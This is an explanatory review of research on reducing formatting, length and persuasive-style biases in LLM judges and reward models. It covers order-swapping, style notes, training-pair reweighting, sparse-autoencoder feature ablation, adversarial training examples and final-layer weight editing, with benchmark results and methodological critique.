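Soumik's strongest prompt combined reasoning with a scoring rubric and had Claude judge every pair in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% but did not reduce its preference for markdown, which was 0.73, slightly higher than with the basic prompt.

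### Why swapping the order doesn't help

A common remedy for bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers. Soumik kept the verdict if both runs agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. This method changed the preference for markdown by at most 0.06.

When the two answers swap places, each keeps its formatting. If a judge picks the markdown version in both orders, its verdict therefore stands. If a judge always picks the first answer, the result is a tie, but this doesn't change Soumik's score, which averages both orders, so the two verdicts had already cancelled out. Apart from random variation, the score can change only when the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other.

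Swapping can also lower accuracy. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% with swapping. Having the judges reason first worked better there. It raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, although the other four judges gained at most 4 points. Claude may have been less swayed by the attractive wrong answers, or it may just have checked the instructions more carefully.

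### Telling the judge what style it is reading

None of the strategies Soumik describes tells the judge to disregard formatting. Ji and colleagues tried a similar instruction with judges of research ideas, asking them to consider the influence of style before scoring. The instruction barely changed the average results, and it made one judge, Qwen3.5-4B, worse on all three of their measures.

Their other approach, SciStyleExtractor, gives the judge more specific help without changing the judge itself. A small separate model reads each idea and writes a note describing its style, roughly how far that style is from neutral, and what the judge should not reward. To train the extractor, Ji and colleagues had a judge score ideas using ideal notes, then adjusted the extractor until its own notes led to similar scores.

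The table shows averages for the four general-purpose judges across all three levels of literature. In the last row, the weaker idea has persuasive wording.

| Measure | No help | Style-aware prompt | Notes from a large language model | SciStyleExtractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style bias (lower is better) | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.999 | 0.501 |
| Substance recognised | 50.4% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 75.9% |
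| Strong plain idea preferred | 55.4% | 57.1% | 85.3% | 89.9% |

The extractor had much more effect on the last two measures than on style bias. Style bias fell in six of the twelve combinations of judge and literature and rose in the other six, including all three for Qwen3.5-27B.

Such help can go too far. With the notes from a large language model, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the strong plain idea to the weak, persuasively worded one every time. A judge can get that result simply by distrusting persuasive wording. But the share of pairs in which Qwen3.5-4B recognised better substance fell from 80.0% to 49.7%, and its style bias doubled.

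Distrust may therefore explain part of the rise from 55.4% to 89.9% with SciStyleExtractor too. It is less likely to explain the gain in recognising substance, because only one of the three kinds of pair in that measure gives the weaker idea persuasive wording. Testing pairs with the strong idea worded persuasively and the weak one plainly would settle whether distrust plays a part. Ji and colleagues tested the extractor only on SciStyleBench, so it's unclear how well it handles styles not in that benchmark.

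### How a small imbalance becomes a firm preference

Reward models take no instructions, so changing their preferences means changing the training or the model itself. Those preferences may come from the training data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of open preference datasets in which the longer answer was chosen 56% to 63% of the time.

That is a mild imbalance, but reward models can turn it into a strong preference. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of the training pairs and that a reward model can detect nothing except which answer is longer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it minimises its training error by giving the longer answer a lead of

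ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. But a test of accuracy counts only which score is higher, so this model would pick the longer answer 100% of the time. A real reward model also detects differences in quality, and the length bonus matters most when it finds little else to separate the answers.

### Giving some training pairs more weight

If the data causes the preference, changing how much each pair counts should change the preference. Wang and colleagues did this without collecting new pairs:

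1. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs in the usual way.
2. They made 400 slightly different versions of it by nudging its internal parameters at random, while keeping it close to the original and good at its training task.
3. They measured each version's error on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. If the versions that did better on a training pair also tended to do better on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should help on Hard.
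4. They set a target of more error on Easy pairs and less on Normal and Hard ones, then calculated the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it.
5. They trained a new reward model with those weights.

An ordinary pair has a weight of 1, and a pair with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers for those pairs.

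The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
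| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and the average of the three levels fell by only 0.4. The same base model, trained on the same answers, therefore had a much weaker preference for rich presentation, which is good evidence that much of the preference came from the training labels.

But the results varied widely by domain. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared and Normal accuracy held steady, which is close to what removing a bias should do. Easy and Hard accuracy were both still about 8 points below Normal, so differences in presentation lowered the model's accuracy somewhat, but now about equally in either direction. In code, almost nothing changed. On harmless safety prompts, the preference reversed and Normal accuracy dropped by 17 points.

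Wang and colleagues traced much of the safety problem to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was at least twice as long. Because these pairs taught a preference for length, Patterning had given them an average weight of only 0.27, with more than a quarter of them reversed. But the pairs also taught against refusing harmless requests. When the team set these pairs' weights back to 1 and retrained, the drop in Easy accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6.

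A more detailed target, with separate goals for each domain, also avoided most of the safety problem. It raised overall Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.6.

### Removing a preference or reversing it

Length was the surface feature most closely related to the weights, so Wang and colleagues tested whether weighting by length alone would work as well. They lowered a pair's weight in proportion to how much longer its chosen answer was and raised it when the rejected answer was longer. Pairs with extreme differences kept a weight of 1. The table gives results from a single run of each method.

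| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 74.0 |
| Patterning | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

The length-only model has replaced the original's preference for rich answers with a preference for plain ones. Its Hard accuracy is clearly the highest, but its Easy accuracy is worse than guessing. When the styles match, it still finds mistakes almost as well as the original, with Normal accuracy only 3.3 points lower.

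It overshot because the weights were large. If the chosen answer's length advantage was one standard deviation above average, the pair's weight was about −1.5, so training treated the shorter, rejected answer as the better one and counted the pair about one and a half times. Wang and colleagues set the strength to match the scale of patterning's weights, not to get the best result, and they acknowledge that a weaker version might work better.

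Patterning does not seem to have reduced the preference for markdown separately from the preference for length. Among training pairs with answers of similar length, its weights had almost no correlation with the number of headers or bullets. This may also be why results on code didn't improve, since RM-Bench's code answers differ less in length between styles than those in other domains.

The test is also circular, because the team used RM-Bench's own pairs both to calculate the weights and to measure the improvement. RewardBench 2 provides a partial check, though the team had also consulted it when choosing its settings. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points over the five runs, or by 4.3 with the more detailed target. A fairer test would calculate the weights from half of RM-Bench and measure the improvement on the other half.

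The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in the 2-billion version and 13.6 points in the 27-billion version, but lowered Easy accuracy by slightly more than that in both. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points. Reusing the weights avoids repeating a calculation that took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors.

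### Switching off the features that detect markdown

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) targets markdown directly, without retraining the reward model. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 markdown answers, each with a plain copy that removed only the formatting marks, which avoids the missing text in RM-Bench's plain answers. The team looked for features that were consistently more active on the markdown versions, then set the ten best candidates to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

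Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models detect formatting early, as a surface feature. But they searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders worked poorly beyond those, so formatting may also have effects in later layers. The autoencoders came from the base model, before any training on preferences, so it's likely that the base model could already detect markdown and that preference training taught it to reward markdown.

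Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average across six reward models. The table shows the changes for two of them and for a further model built on Gemma.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 |

Normal accuracy barely moved, so these models can reward markdown less without losing much ability to spot errors. But much of the preference remains, since the edit closed only 14 points of the Skywork model's original gap of about 42 between Easy and Hard. RM-Bench's richer answers are also usually longer and more detailed, and an edit aimed at markdown may not affect the models' preference for those qualities.

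Designing a fix with the test itself can also increase its measured gain. When Sun and colleagues picked the features using pairs from RM-Bench instead of their own, the Skywork model's gain on Hard rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points, so roughly 4 points of the larger gain came from using the benchmark's own answers.

### Training on attractive wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues created new training examples to go with JudgeBiasBench. GPT-4o wrote extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and emphasised one of the features that bias judges, such as attractive formatting or length. The team trained reward models to score the chosen answer above both the ordinary rejected answer and these new ones. For judges that write verdicts, the team first provided examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

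The table compares judges trained without and with the new examples.

| Test | Reward model, Qwen2.5 7B | Reward model, Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict-writing judge, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts lost after rewriting | 33.3% → 12.2% | 31.2% → 9.3% | 20.7% → 10.8% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 77.0% → 75.5% | 79.8% → 77.2% | 73.1% → 72.1% |
| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | 56.9% → 80.5% | 60.0% → 83.7% | 64.9% → 77.4% |
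| JudgeBench | 60.9% → 58.3% | 60.6% → 56.6% | 53.4% → 49.7% |
| RM-Bench overall | 69.8% → 71.3% | 67.3% → 70.1% | 61.8% → 59.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 1 to 3 points. But all three judges ended up more accurate on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, whereas a judge that ignored style would do about equally well on both. The judges may have learned to treat attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer, because answers with an emphasised bias were always wrong in the new training examples, and the worse answer always has the biased feature in JudgeBiasBench's rewritten pairs. The filter that removed pairs after rewriting could also have made the rewritten pairs easier, but before the new training the judges did much worse on them than on the originals.

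These figures pool all the biases that apply to each kind of judge, so they don't show how much the preference for formatting changed. The original training pairs came from a different dataset than the test pairs, but the training examples and the test covered the same types of bias. On other benchmarks, RM-Bench scores rose for the reward models and fell for the verdict-writing judge, while JudgeBench scores fell for all three judges. The RM-Bench figures also average the three levels, so they don't show whether the preference for formatting reversed.

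Training the verdict-writing judge on more biased pairs did not help much. When the mix changed from one biased pair for every four ordinary ones to equal numbers of each, the judge's share of lost verdicts rose from 10.8% to 11.9%, and its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

### Editing the final layer

BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, leaves nearly the whole reward model untouched. The final layer of a reward model multiplies its internal summary of an answer by a list of weights, w, to produce the score. Using preference pairs and controlled rewrites, the team trained an encoder to measure features such as length and confidence within that summary. They then found the direction C in which the summary tends to change as a feature increases, and edited the weights:

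new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The product w · C measures how closely the score follows the feature, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − λ. Setting λ to 0.5 halves this link, and setting it to 1 removes it. A value above 1 would overcorrect by reversing the link.

For each feature, Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out ordinary pairs within a fixed limit. On a new test set, the program uses the answers and their scores, but not the labels, to find the features that seem to affect the scores most, then applies the edits for those features.

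The table shows average accuracy for five reward models. The last column is a comparison method, RRM, that trains the reward model further.

| Test | Original | BiasReducer, several edits | RRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 71.6% |

The edits come from a separate preference dataset, and every model improved on every test. This is better evidence that the gains carry over than an improvement on one benchmark would be, even though the program has access to the test answers before it selects its edits.

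But in all three tests, the better answer in every pair is the plainer one, so a judge biased towards plain answers would also do well. On Arena-StyleConflict, where people had voted for the shorter answer, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, and InternLM2-7B's rose from 50.7% to 69.6%. Either model could have become better at recognising good short answers or just more inclined to pick short ones.

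Liu and colleagues also used the edited RM-Mistral-7B to choose among chat models' answers and to train those models. Wordiness and flattery decreased, while quality stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all three, so these results depend on another AI judge.
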